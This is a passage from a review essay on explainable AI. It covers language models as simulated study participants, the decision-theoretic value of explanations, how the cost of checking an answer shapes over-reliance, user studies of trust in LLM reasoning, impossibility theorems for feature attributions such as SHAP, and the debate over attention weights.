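The overall average of 0.65 is less impressive than it sounds, because three conditions can appear in only six orders. Random guessing would produce a positive correlation half the time and the exact order one time in six. A correlation of 0.5 means that two neighbouring conditions have swapped places, and if they are the top two, the language model has ranked the wrong condition first. The loan figure measures whether language models, like people, were less willing to follow costlier plans, not whether they agreed with people's ratings.

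The match between language models and people was least certain for improving a model, the task that involved the most work. In the original study, 70 healthcare professionals edited a model's training data using explanations. Only five of the 14 language models had a confidence interval entirely above zero, and two ranked the explanations in nearly the opposite order from people.

Kenny and colleagues show that a language model simulating users should rank two explanations correctly, even if its scores are wrong, when its errors differ by less than the gap between the users' scores. Suppose people get 70% right with one explanation and 64% with another, while the model gets 90% and 86%. The model's scores are 20 and 22 points too high, a difference of two points. That is less than the six-point gap between the people's scores, so the order stays the same. Small gaps are easily reversed or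 erased by such errors, and Haag's meta-analysis suggests that most gaps between explanations are small.

A language model that already knows the answers is a more serious problem, because no explanation can help it much. Kenny and colleagues had this problem in a text version of the task with AI advice. The language models did so well unaided that the researchers left the results out of their main analysis, so the average of 0.65 excludes a case where the method had trouble.

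*Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a similar gap in telling AI-written text from human writing. A language model playing the participant was right 76.4% of the time with explanations, while people were close to chance. Explanations tuned on people's decisions raised human accuracy to 63.8%. Those tuned on the decisions of the language model, which hardly needed explanations, worked less well.

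*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) examined the problem in forward simulation. It repeated and extended the tests in *ConSim* (2025), in which language models predict a text classifier's output with the help of explanations. On several datasets, a language model given the category names but no examples or explanations agreed with the classifier more than 70% of the time. The researchers had chosen the texts so that the classifier was wrong on half of them, so the language model must have shared many of its mistakes. Explanations changed few answers. They helped most on a dataset of easily confused emotions, where the language model was less able to do the task by itself.

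*ConSim* had tried to prevent this by replacing the category names with labels such as "Class 1". Poché and colleagues found that the anonymous labels reward explanations for revealing what the labels stand for. They invented an explanation that merely names the category, so that a text in Class 1 comes with the word "surgeon". It scored higher than every real method in the test, although it gives no information about how the classifier works. They recommend including such an explanation in any comparison of this kind, to check whether the winning method does more than reveal the categories.

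Before simulated participants could help find a general law, they would also have to predict how the ranking of explanations changes from one task to another. Kenny and colleagues could not check this because they took each task from a different study with its own set of explanations. A better test would use the same explanations on two tasks where people's rankings are known to differ. LIME and SHAP would suit this test, since people did better with LIME on what-if questions and with SHAP on debugging. A language model that did better with the same method on both tasks would not help distinguish them, however well it matched people on one of them.

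## The value of an explanation for a decision and the cost of checking it

Some tasks leave little room for an explanation to improve decisions. If loan officers already decide nearly as well as the applications allow, even a large experiment will show little benefit from LIME or SHAP. In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman use decision theory to calculate this room for improvement before anyone tests an explanation.

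### A biopsy as a decision problem

Researchers first have to describe the task in four parts. The states are the possible facts the person is uncertain about, and the prior gives the probability of each state before the person learns anything about the case. The actions are the person's options, and the utility function scores every combination of action and state.

Guo and colleagues use the example of a doctor deciding whether a patient needs a biopsy.

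| | Disease present | Disease absent |
|---|---|---|
| Biopsy | 1 | 0 |
| No biopsy | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Skipping the biopsy scores 0.5 either way, because the doctor then never finds out whether the patient was ill.

Suppose 40% of patients have the disease. A doctor who knows nothing else scores 0.4 on average by ordering a biopsy for everyone and 0.5 by ordering none, so the best possible score is 0.5. Now suppose X-rays look suspicious for 40% of patients, and 80% of those patients have the disease. The best policy is to biopsy only the patients with suspicious X-rays, which scores (0.4 × 0.8) + (0.6 × 0.5) = 0.62. The value of information is the improvement in the best possible score, here 0.62 − 0.50 = 0.12.

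In general, for a signal v (such as an X-ray), an action a, a state s and a utility function u,

value of information = average over v of [max over a of E(u(a, s) | v)] − max over a of E(u(a, s))

The percentages above are invented, but Guo and colleagues estimated the same value, about 0.12, from hospital records that include chest X-rays and blood tests for heart problems. That is roughly 25% of the score without information, so they concluded that explanations might help.

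The result depends heavily on the utilities. If skipping a biopsy scores 0.8 instead of 0.5, a doctor who never orders one averages 0.8, and so does a doctor who biopsies only the suspicious cases. The same X-rays are then worth nothing. Two hospitals with nominally the same task could therefore gain very different amounts from explanations. When the utilities are uncertain, Guo and colleagues suggest repeating the calculation for a range of them and using the lowest result.

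### Why an ideal reasoner needs no explanation

Suppose the doctor also sees a model's prediction and a heatmap explaining it. An ideal reasoner would know how often the disease occurs with each combination of X-ray, prediction and heatmap, and would choose the action with the highest expected score. Guo and colleagues prove that such a reasoner gains nothing from the heatmap.

The proof relies on the fact that the explanation method computes the heatmap from the X-ray and the prediction. Anyone who has both and can calculate without limit could work out the heatmap, so seeing it cannot change the probability of disease:

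p(disease | X-ray, prediction, heatmap) = p(disease | X-ray, prediction)

If the probabilities are the same, so are the best action and its expected score. By the same argument, the prediction adds nothing for an ideal reasoner who has all the information the model used.

Any benefit from such an explanation must therefore come from human limits. Guo and colleagues describe two kinds of people it could help. One takes in only a blurred version of the X-ray and may find the heatmap easier to read. The other knows the probabilities but sometimes picks the wrong action, and may use the heatmap to judge whether the prediction is right. Someone who knows nothing about how X-rays, predictions and disease are related could not use the heatmap in either way. This fits Berger and colleagues' suggestion that people need feedback on the right answers before explanations can help them.

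The proof doesn't cover explanations that add information missing from the question, such as a document retrieved to support the answer. It also assumes that the person is uncertain about the case and not about the model. Two loan models could both give an applicant a 38% chance of repayment, although only one uses gender. The application and the score would be the same, but accurate attributions for the two models would differ. A compliance officer could therefore learn something from an explanation even with unlimited powers of reasoning.

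### Three values

Guo and colleagues define three values. In the invented example, suppose doctors who see the X-ray and the prediction but no explanation biopsy 40% of patients, and 65% of those have the disease. They score (0.4 × 0.65) + (0.6 × 0.5) = 0.56. With an explanation, they still biopsy 40% of patients, but 75% of those have the disease, so they score 0.60.

| Value | What it compares | Example |
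|---|---|---|
| Theoretic | Best possible score with the case information and without it | 0.62 − 0.50 = 0.12 |
| Human-complementary | Best possible score with the case information and best possible score from people's decisions alone | 0.62 − 0.56 = 0.06 |
| Behavioural | People's actual scores with the explanation and without it | 0.60 − 0.56 = 0.04 |

The behavioural value is the explanation's usefulness. The human-complementary value is how much people could still improve on their own decisions, and in this example the explanation produces two thirds of that improvement.

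The theoretic value depends only on the decision problem, so LIME, SHAP and a heatmap of random pixels all have the same theoretic value for the biopsy decision. Guo and colleagues intended this, because a task where case information hardly matters is a poor test of any explanation.

Guo and colleagues compare methods by calculating how well an ideal reasoner could do with the explanation alone. On the hospital data, similar cases carried more information about the disease than LIME or SHAP did, but all of them carried far less than the X-rays. Guo and colleagues warn that this ranking may not match how useful the methods are in practice. They could not check this because they had no real doctors' decisions and instead applied a rule to radiology reports.

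### Reviews of hotels, books and beer

They did have real decisions for the two older experiments, in which people spotted deceptive hotel reviews or judged whether reviews of books and beer were positive.

| Task | Explanation | Change in accuracy, percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive hotel reviews | Highlighted words | 10 (7 to 13) |
| Deceptive hotel reviews | Similar reviews | 8 (4 to 11) |
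| Deceptive hotel reviews | Randomly highlighted words | 7 (3 to 10) |
| Sentiment of book reviews | Four kinds | 0 to 1 for each kind |
| Sentiment of beer reviews | Four kinds | −2 to 0 for each kind |

People were poor at spotting deception, and without explanations their decisions captured only about 20% of the theoretical value. The highlighted words and similar reviews contained about 25% to 40% of the information that people's decisions lacked. In the sentiment task, nearly all the explanations added almost no information to what people's decisions already reflected. Guo and colleagues argue that their method could have used a pilot study without explanations to predict the disappointing sentiment results.

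That would make human-complementary value a promising task characteristic for a law, since researchers can measure it before they test any explanation. But the two tasks are a small sample, and their results were already known.

The random highlights are a problem for this interpretation because they produced most of the gain that real highlights did, and the remaining three points could easily be chance. Randomly chosen words should not help anyone recognise a fake review, so perhaps any highlighting made people more willing to follow the model. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) raises this possibility for a group of studies that includes the one on hotel reviews. In those studies the model was much more accurate than the people, so even blind trust in it would improve their accuracy.

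The calculated limits are also approximate. Every review is different, so an ideal reasoner could memorise which ones were fake and appear perfect. To avoid this, Guo and colleagues sorted similar reviews into at most 100 groups and calculated values for the groups. They point out that people in an experiment should then see the grouped information too, or they could exceed the calculated limits, but the participants in these older experiments had read the full reviews.

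### Auditing a model for toxic training data

Guo and colleagues also applied their method to an audit, a task closer to the compliance officer's. They trained one language model on toxic online comments and another on harmless ones. The auditor sees a prompt and a continuation and has to decide which model wrote the continuation.

The explanations came from a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of features, many of which respond to a recognisable pattern in text. There were five types of explanation, which described from one to five of the most important features.

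| Features described | Change in accuracy, percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 (−1 to 1) |
| 2 | 0 (−1 to 7) |
| 3 | 2 (1 to 3) |
| 4 | 3 (2 to 4) |
| 5 | 4 (3 to 5) |

Three features contained nearly all the information an ideal reasoner could use, but the auditors' accuracy kept rising until they were shown five. Guo and colleagues conclude that the auditors were not using all the information in the explanations and might do better with training.

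However, the language model Qwen3-14B made all the decisions instead of people, and it had also written the feature descriptions. A person might stop reading after two descriptions, whereas a language model processes a fifth as readily as the first, so these results don't show how many features a human auditor should see. Also, only the instructions with explanations described Qwen3-14B as a security analyst. This probably matters little, because the same instructions with a single feature produced no gain.

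### When checking is worth the effort

A large human-complementary value means that people could do better, but the explanation still has to help them do so. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) propose that whether it helps depends on effort. People can accept the AI's answer, solve the task themselves or use the explanation to check the answer. According to this account, explanations reduce over-reliance when they make checking much easier than solving.

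A simplified version shows what the account predicts. Let *a* be the AI's accuracy and *b* the benefit of a right answer. Someone who accepts every answer gets the benefit with probability *a*, so making sure of the answer is worth an extra (1 − *a*)*b*. Ignoring the work that remains after a check exposes an error, an explanation changes what the person does when

cost of checking < (1 − *a*)*b* < cost of solving

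Suppose the AI is right 80% of the time and a right answer earns 50 cents. Making sure the answer is right is worth 10 cents on average. If solving the task takes 15 cents' worth of effort and checking an explanation takes 5, people will accept the AI's answer when there is no explanation and check it when there is one. If solving takes only 2 cents' worth of effort, they will solve the task themselves with or without an explanation. If solving still takes 15 but checking takes 12, they will accept the answer even with an explanation.

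Explanations are useful only for tasks between these extremes, which may partly explain why Haag found such a small average effect. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that many earlier experiments used explanations that saved no effort. For example, if an explanation lists the ingredients in a photographed meal, estimating the calories in each and adding them up takes about as much work as estimating the total directly.

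### Five experiments with mazes

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account on 731 people, who had to find which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Its usual explanation was a highlighted path, which went through a wall when the answer was wrong.

| Study | What varied | People | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Maze size, with or without a highlighted path | 340 | Paths reduced over-reliance in large mazes, with no clear effect in small or medium ones |
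| 2 | Highlighted path or written directions | 340, half from Study 1 | Less over-reliance with highlighted paths |
| 3 | How obvious the AI's errors were | 286, all but 31 from earlier studies | No over-reliance when the path turned blue after crossing a wall |
| 4 | Bonus of 1 or 50 cents per correct answer | 114 | Less over-reliance with the larger bonus |
| 5 | Pay that people would give up for an explanation | 76 | They gave up more for medium mazes than small ones, and more for highlighted paths than written directions |

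The first study is weaker evidence for the conditional law than it appears. Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the effect of explanations separately for each maze size and did not test whether the effects differed. A rough calculation from their published intervals suggests that the effects in large and small mazes could be the same. The small mazes were also so easy that everyone in a pilot test had solved them. People had little reason to follow a wrong suggestion there, so an explanation had little over-reliance to reduce.

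Study 2 better isolates the effort of checking. Both groups received the same path, but one had to trace it from written instructions such as "left, up, right". The written version was no better than having no explanation. A law based only on an explanation's content wouldn't predict this difference. The comparison wasn't fully randomised, though, because the researchers recruited everyone in the written group after Study 1.

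The result with the blue path comes from only 15 people and would be hard to achieve outside a maze. A system that can mark where its reasoning fails can already detect that its answer is wrong, and could withdraw it. The highlighted paths were also idealised, since they always showed accurately how the AI reached its answer. Vasconcelos and colleagues say they don't know whether the results extend to imperfect explanations, high-stakes decisions or tasks without a correct answer.

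### Explanations that settle the answer

Fok and Weld argue that an explanation helps people make decisions only to the extent that it lets them verify the AI's answer. Few explanations do, because most show how the model reached its answer rather than whether the answer is right.

They model their argument on a class of mathematical problems that are hard to solve but easy to check. Colouring a complicated map with three colours so that no neighbouring countries match can take a very long time, but anyone can check a finished colouring border by border. A path through a maze can be checked in the same way, but finding that it crosses a wall proves only that this path fails, and another may still work.

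A small change to the task can remove the benefit. If the task is to find the closest of three exits, a path to one exit doesn't show that it is the closest. Fok and Weld predict that showing the shortest paths to all three exits would help, although people would still have to trust that no shorter paths exist.

The type of explanation does not determine whether people can verify the answer. If an explanation highlights the encyclopedia sentence that gives Einstein's birthplace, a reader can confirm where he was born. If it highlights the words "special effects wowed me" in a film review, the reader still can't tell whether the review is positive, because the reviewer may go on to call the film terrible. A meta-analysis that groups explanations by type would put these two together because both highlight text, which may be one reason why such groupings predict so little.

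On this view, faithfulness matters less than whether an explanation helps someone check the decision. A mathematician can use a proof to confirm an AI's answer even if the proof is unfaithful because the AI invented it after guessing the answer. A complete list of a large model's weights is faithful, but nobody could use it to check a decision. Fok and Weld limit their argument to single decisions and accept that faithful explanations may be better for debugging or auditing a model.

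Even an inaccurate AI can help people who can check its answers. Fok and Weld imagine someone who classifies images correctly 80% of the time, working with an AI that is right only 10% of the time. If the person recognises every correct answer and otherwise works alone, their accuracy rises to 0.1 + (0.9 × 0.8) = 82%.

To support their claim, they list 29 results from earlier experiments. In five, the explanations let people verify the AI's answer, and in all five, people with the AI outperformed both people alone and the AI alone. Of the 24 where the explanations did not allow verification, people with the AI outperformed both in only three, and in those three they did equally well when shown just the AI's answers and confidence.

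The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld classified the explanations after the results were known. Their table includes two experiments with written arguments about multiple-choice questions. They judged that the arguments let people verify the AI's answer in the experiment that succeeded but not in the one that failed, and other readers might have disagreed. Requiring a person with AI help to be more accurate than either alone is also a stricter test than whether the explanation is useful. An explanation can help people more than the AI's advice alone and still leave them less accurate than the AI.

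Guo and colleagues reject the claim that explanations must allow verification. A warning that a model is often wrong about self-employed applicants could prompt a loan officer to rely on what they know about the business, even though it verifies nothing. In the apartment-price experiments described earlier, a message about an unusual layout helped people correct the model without showing them the right price. Explanations may therefore be useful even when they don't help people verify an answer, though verification may be one way they help.

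### Tests with language models

Language models usually give reasons with their answers, and since 2025 several experiments have tested whether those reasons help people catch mistakes. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people difficult factual questions with answers from a fictional AI. They varied whether each answer came with an explanation, links to sources or both.

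| Response | Accepted when right | Accepted when wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67% | 78% |
| Answer and explanation | 78% | 83% |
| Answer and sources | 73% | 68% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 80% | 77% |

Explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers, whereas sources helped them tell the two apart. This is what we would expect if people need a way to check answers. But 189 of the 308 people never clicked on a source, so the links may have worked partly in other ways, such as by making people more cautious.

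Some of the explanations contradicted themselves. One stated that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People accepted 70% of wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself and 83% when it was consistent. Contradictions are unusually easy to check for because doing so requires no outside knowledge. But only three questions had contradictory explanations, and those questions may have differed in other ways.

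Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, studied people who had little chance of checking an AI's answers. They showed high school graduates problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, with AI answers that were right half the time. Each condition had 25 people, and each person judged eight answers. The last column below is calculated from the published accuracy figures.

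| Explanation | Accepted when right | Accepted when wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 53% |
| The model's full reasoning | 76% | 55% |
| Argument for the answer | 75% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 68% | 47% |

In the study by Palod and colleagues, the model's reasoning made people much more likely to accept right answers and hardly changed how often they accepted wrong ones, so their overall accuracy rose from 54% to 60%. Usefulness can therefore increase without any fall in over-reliance, which the law about the cost of checking doesn't predict. Palod and colleagues draw a less favourable conclusion, that the reasoning persuades people whether or not the answer is correct.

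Over-reliance was lowest when people saw arguments on both sides, but the six-point difference from no explanation has a margin of error of about 14 points. An exploratory analysis in *Confirmation bias* (2025) similarly found that people who saw a language model's arguments for both possible answers were more accurate when the model's own guess was wrong. There was no evidence that people working with the model were more accurate than the model alone.

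The value of an explanation also depends on the ability of the person checking the answer. In *Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026), 19 students judged a model's answers to competition mathematics problems. They were right 84% of the time when they saw only the answer and 81% when they also saw the model's working, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Language models that had to judge without reasoning first improved from 55% to 85% when they saw the working. This fits the idea that explanations save effort only for those who would struggle to solve the task, although the comparison is between students and machines.

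Zhu and colleagues then used language models as judges to compare the explanations of seven other models. The most accurate models tended to give explanations that were among the least helpful for judging whether an answer was right, and the gap was mostly in wrong answers. Outside information, such as a fact-check or a comparison with the model's other attempts at the problem, helped the judges, but rewording the explanations did not. If people respond the same way, checking will become harder as models improve, and it will seem less worthwhile because errors will be rarer.

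The layout of an explanation can still make errors easier to find, as it did in the mazes. Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, showed 125 people solutions to school mathematics problems, most of which contained a planted error. People checked 85.6% of the solutions correctly with an interactive diagram, compared with 73.5% when the same steps were in ordinary text, and took 57.9 seconds on each instead of 64.7. The diagram also came with colours, a summary and navigation buttons, so the experiment doesn't show which feature helped. It also had no group without explanations, because the task was to check the explanation.

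An explanation can also discourage people from checking. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 people assessed an AI's verdicts on factual claims and could open the underlying documents with one click. They generally found the documents the most useful source of information but used them less when the AI also gave a written explanation. People tended to rely on the explanations if they trusted the AI more and on the documents if they trusted it less.

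A persuasive explanation can change the inequality by raising the accuracy that people attribute to the AI. If they come to believe it is right 95% of the time instead of 80%, verifying a 50-cent answer seems worth 2.5 cents instead of 10, so a 5-cent check no longer seems worthwhile. The explanation may therefore increase over-reliance even if it makes checking cheaper. The maze experiments could not show this well because Vasconcelos and colleagues deliberately removed features that might affect trust.

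### How far the two accounts reach

Guo and colleagues' calculations provide a common measure for any task with a knowable right answer and an agreed utility function. A hospital and a bank could each report what share of the human-complementary value an explanation delivered, even if they score decisions in different units. Researchers could also test whether explanations are more useful on tasks where this value is larger. But the value is only an upper limit on what better use of the information could achieve, and even when it is high, all existing explanations can fall far short of it.

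The measure is much harder to apply when people disagree about the right answer or how serious each mistake is. Moderators may dispute whether a comment is toxic, and a rejected applicant's best option depends on how hard it would be for them to earn more or pay off a debt. Guo and colleagues can calculate values for a range of utilities, but the range may be so wide that the lowest value is close to zero for most tasks.

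The checking-cost account predicts the direction of an effect, even for explanation methods that don't exist yet. To predict its size, researchers would have to measure the effort of solving a case and the effort of checking an explanation, perhaps by timing people as they do each. None of these experiments measured both across a range of real tasks. Researchers would also need to measure how much the explanation changes people's trust, since this can outweigh the effort saved.

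Fok and Weld acknowledge that many decisions cannot be verified. Two loan applicants with identical records may receive the same prediction, yet one may repay and the other default. An explanation could help a loan officer notice that the model used the wrong income, but it could not show whether the applicant will repay.

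## Theorems on what feature attributions can and cannot show

A rejected loan applicant wants to know how the model would respond to a change, such as lower credit utilisation. Unlike the loan officer's question of whether the applicant will repay, this question is about the model, so a feature attribution can answer it only if it contains information about that response. Researchers can check mathematically whether it does, without recruiting participants, and one proof can cover a whole family of methods.

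*Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves the best-known result of this kind, which is that SHAP, Integrated Gradients and similar methods can be no better than guessing at answering some questions about a model's behaviour.

### Two models with the same attribution

The theorem covers methods that have two properties:

- Completeness: the weights add up to the difference between the model's output for this input and its average output for a reference group.
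- Linearity: attributions add up in the same way as models. If a model adds a score for utilisation to a score for income, utilisation gets the weight it would have if its score were the whole model.

SHAP has both properties, as does Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's slopes along a straight path from a reference input to the actual one. The properties seem reasonable for dividing credit among features, but attributions that satisfy them can show little about what would happen if a feature changed. In a model with only one feature, for example, completeness requires that feature's attribution to equal the output minus the average output.

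Suppose two models estimate the chance of repayment from utilisation alone. The reference group is five earlier applicants, and the new applicant has a utilisation of 70%.

| Utilisation | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 70% | 80% |
| 30% | 60% | 50% |
| 50% | 50% | 30% |
| 70% (the applicant) | 40% | 40% |
| 90% | 30% | 50% |
| Average | 50% | 50% |

Both models give the applicant a 40% chance, 10 points below the average, so every complete method gives utilisation a weight of −10 points. If the applicant cuts utilisation to 50%, Model A's estimate rises to 50% and the bank in the earlier example approves the loan, but Model B's estimate falls to 30%. Adding the same income score to both models wouldn't tell them apart, because linearity keeps the weight of utilisation at −10 points.

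A weight of zero can mislead too. Under Model A, utilisation gets a weight of zero for an applicant at 50%, although any change in utilisation would change the estimate. A zero could similarly mislead a compliance officer about gender if its effect depends on other features. A model could favour women with long credit histories and penalise women with short ones, and SHAP could still give gender a weight of zero for one of the women it favours.

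### Why this amounts to guessing

Suppose someone who sees a weight of −10 concludes 70% of the time that cutting utilisation would help. They will then be right about Model A 70% of the time and wrong about Model B 70% of the time, which gives a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 30%. Someone who never saw the attribution and answered "yes" at random 70% of the time would do equally well.

Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this holds for any rule that turns a complete and linear attribution into an answer:

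sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

Both quantities refer to the worst case among the models that the person considers possible. These models must include pairs like A and B, which differ near the applicant and compensate elsewhere. Functions made of straight segments meet this condition if they can have enough segments, and neural networks meet it easily. The proof applies to finding changes that would reverse a decision and to checking whether a model relies on a feature it should ignore.

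A SHAP weight of −10 correctly measures how far utilisation moves this applicant's estimate from the average, and the theorem doesn't show that such weights are wrong. The applicant's mistake is using the weight to answer a different question.

### Asking the model directly

A worst case might never occur in practice, so *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022), the preprint of the same work, also reports experiments. It plots the rate of correct detections from each method's attributions against the rate of false alarms. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were often close to the diagonal line that guessing produces.

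The plain gradient, which is the model's slope at the input, did better on some questions. It isn't complete, so the theorem doesn't cover it. If straight lines join the points in the table above, the slopes at 70% have opposite signs, because each extra percentage point of utilisation between 50% and 90% lowers Model A's estimate by half a point and raises Model B's by the same amount. The gradient therefore distinguishes the two models, as long as the applicant is considering changes within the range where the slope stays the same.

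Bilodeau and colleagues also prove that someone who has defined a question about a model precisely can answer it by running the model on changed inputs, with an error that shrinks as the number of runs grows. If a question took 20,000 runs, a loan model that needs a millisecond per application could finish in 20 seconds.

Many questions need far fewer runs of the model. The applicant considering a utilisation of 50% needs one run, and trying every whole percentage below 70% takes 70. Questions about combinations need more, because five features with 20 possible values each give 3.2 million combinations. Running the model also requires access to it, which the applicant doesn't have, and a person who doesn't yet know what to ask can't use this approach.

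The result of such a run is a counterfactual explanation, so the theorem is a reason to answer what-if questions with explanations that come from testing the change.

### Eight methods, different neighbourhoods

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, offer a more general way to match a method to a question. They show that eight popular attribution methods all do the same thing. Each method creates altered versions of the input, called a neighbourhood, and finds the linear model that best imitates the original on them:

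best imitation = the linear model g with the smallest average loss between f and g over the neighbourhood

The loss measures how badly the imitation matches the original model f. The methods differ only in their neighbourhoods and losses.

| Method | Neighbourhood | What the linear model has to match |
|---|---|---|
| C-LIME | Random noise added to the input | Outputs |
| SmoothGrad | Random noise added to the input | Slopes |
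| Plain gradient | Vanishingly small noise added to the input | Slopes |
| Integrated Gradients | All features scaled down together, by any factor from 1 to 0 | Slopes |
| Gradient × Input | All features scaled down together, by a factor close to 1 | Slopes |
| LIME, KernelSHAP, Occlusion | Some features set to zero, with different patterns for each method | Outputs |

This scheme explains why methods can disagree about the same prediction without any of them being faulty, but Grad-CAM and several other methods don't fit it.

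Han and colleagues then prove a no-free-lunch theorem. If d is the largest error of the linear model that comes closest to f across all inputs, then a linear explanation that fits one neighbourhood well still has a largest error of at least d in some other neighbourhood. For example, every straight line differs from the curve x² by at least 0.5 somewhere between −1 and 1, including any line a method produces to explain the curve at x = 0.5. If f is itself linear, d is zero and one explanation can be right everywhere.

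The second neighbourhood in the proof comes from a search for an input where the explanation fails, and nobody may ever ask about that input. The theorem therefore doesn't show how often the choice of method matters. Han and colleagues' experiments give a better idea. They trained neural networks on two datasets, one on life expectancy by country and one on 9,871 home-equity credit applications. For 100 cases at a time, they altered the features that each method ranked as least important and measured how much the prediction changed, which should be little if the method is good.

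When the researchers set those features to zero, LIME, KernelSHAP, Occlusion, Integrated Gradients and Gradient × Input did best. When they added random noise instead, using the same models and cases, the ranking reversed, and SmoothGrad and the plain gradient did best.

This rules out a single ranking of methods by faithfulness for all questions about nonlinear models. It also supports the conditional law that a question about a certain kind of change needs an explanation that fits the model over that kind of change. The question specifies the change, so a researcher can identify the relevant task feature before seeing any results. In the trend-plus-wave example from the simulated-user experiments, a slope fitted very close to the input was right about a small change but wrong about a large one.

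Han and colleagues add a test for choosing a method, which is that it should reproduce the model exactly whenever the model is simple enough for the explanation to do so. Suppose a linear model subtracts 0.4 points for each percentage point of utilisation. For an applicant at 85%, SmoothGrad and the plain gradient return −0.4, while Integrated Gradients and KernelSHAP, with zero as the reference, return −0.4 × 85 = −34. The applicant can multiply −0.4 by a planned change in utilisation to estimate the change in score, but would have to divide −34 by 85 first. For continuous features, they therefore recommend methods that add noise. For features that are either present or absent, they recommend LIME, KernelSHAP or Occlusion. They found no existing method that suits features with several discrete values, such as the number of late payments.

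These recommendations concern faithfulness, and Han and colleagues leave what people can understand to user studies. One earlier result does fit the law. In the what-if task from Chen, Johnson and colleagues, people did better with LIME than without an explanation, but SHAP didn't help them. The impossibility theorem would lead us to expect SHAP's failure there, although the groups were small.

### How simple a model has to be

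One could object to the impossibility theorem that banks don't use models like Model B. Someone who knew that the estimate was a straight line in utilisation could recover its slope from the attribution, which would be uninformative without that knowledge. The applicant's utilisation is 20 percentage points above the average of 50% and has a weight of −10, so the slope is −10 / 20 = −0.5.

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, work out how much background knowledge is necessary for an explanation to be informative. They start with all the models that a person considers possible and that give the observed prediction, then keep only those that would also give the observed explanation. The explanation is informative if, on a random sample of other inputs, the remaining models can produce fewer patterns of predictions than the starting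 set.

| Explanation | Uninformative if the model could be | Informative if the person knows |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Any smooth function, even one with a limit on its slope | That the slope is limited and changes only gradually |
| SHAP | A decision tree of any depth | A limit on the tree's depth |
| Anchor with exceptions | A decision tree of any depth | A limit on the tree's depth |
| Counterfactual that may not be the closest | A decision tree of any depth, or any continuous function | A limit on the tree's depth, or on how fast the output changes |

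The result for gradients shows that the plain gradient's success on Models A and B also depended on assuming that the models have no small, rapid ripples. Adding 0.001 × sin(1,000,000x) to a model never changes its output by more than 0.001, but can change its slope by up to 1,000. If a model might contain such ripples, its slope at one point gives no information about any other point.

Some explanations avoid the problem because they are stronger statements about the model. An anchor that holds without exception guarantees the model's answer in every case it covers. The closest possible counterfactual is more informative than an arbitrary one because it also shows that no smaller change would alter the model's answer.

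SHAP recovers each feature's contribution exactly in models that add up a separate function of each feature. It is still uninformative for these models if the functions can be trees of any depth because, as with Models A and B, a function's value at one point doesn't determine its value elsewhere.

"Informative" is a low standard, because an explanation meets it by ruling out some model behaviour, even if only in a tiny region around the applicant. That may not be enough to answer the applicant's question. Günther and colleagues suggest reporting the model's stability along with the explanation. They also accept that uninformative explanations may do little harm in data exploration or debugging, where a misleading lead only wastes time. In legal or safety-critical settings, people must be able to draw sound conclusions.

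A bank can choose a model from a simple class. For example, it could require the estimate to fall whenever utilisation rises, which would exclude Model B. But then the applicant would know without any attribution that lower utilisation helps, and would need the explanation only to learn how much it helps.

### Simple models can fail too

Feature attributions can also fail on simple models and functions. Cheon and colleagues found that SHAP often failed to identify a useful change for a logistic regression, one of the simplest kinds of lending model. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that attributions to single features cannot capture some very simple functions with only one group of correlated features, but that attributions to groups of features can. In the lending example from Shanklin and colleagues, high utilisation and a short credit history raise the risk score by 4 points only when they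 occur together. A grouped attribution could give the 4 points to the pair instead of 2 to each.

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove a related result about ranking features by importance. In lending data, annual income and the debt-to-income ratio are often strongly correlated, so a model can rely on either with about equal success. If a bank trains the same model twice with different random starting points, one version may rely mainly on income and the other mainly on the debt ratio. A ranking that places one feature above the other then can't be accurate for each version and also stay the same across both. The only way to avoid this conflict is to leave the two features tied.

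In a survey of 77 public datasets, Caraker and colleagues found such instability in 68%. They recommend averaging SHAP values over at least 25 retrained models and reporting ties. Averaging would suit a scientist who wants to know which features matter in general, but it suits a rejected applicant less well, because a single model made the decision and the average mostly reflects other models. Whether an explanation should be stable or faithful to one model therefore depends on the task, as it would under a conditional law.

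*All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (2026) proves that any single simplified explanation can fail after a modest shift in the kinds of cases a model receives, for example towards self-employed applicants, who were rare in the original data. It recommends comparing a collection of explanations, a broader proposal that includes averaging. The comparison could warn people about uncertainty, but they would still have to decide which explanation to use when the explanations disagree.

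### The dispute over attention weights

Researchers in language processing had a similar argument about attention weights. Many neural networks that process text use attention, a mechanism that gives each word a weight and combines the words accordingly. The weights add up to 1 and are easy to display as a heatmap, so many researchers presented them as explanations of a model's output.

In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Jain and Wallace tested whether words with high attention weights were responsible for a model's output. In one negative film review, the model gave a high weight to "waste". They moved most of the weight to other words, including "was", and the output stayed the same. Across the classification datasets, the correlation between attention weights and a gradient-based measure of importance ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 for a recurrent network, which reads words in order,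 and from 0.65 to 0.81 for a simpler network that processes each word separately. In *Is Attention Interpretable?* (2019), Serrano and Smith likewise found that attention weights are only noisy predictors of importance.

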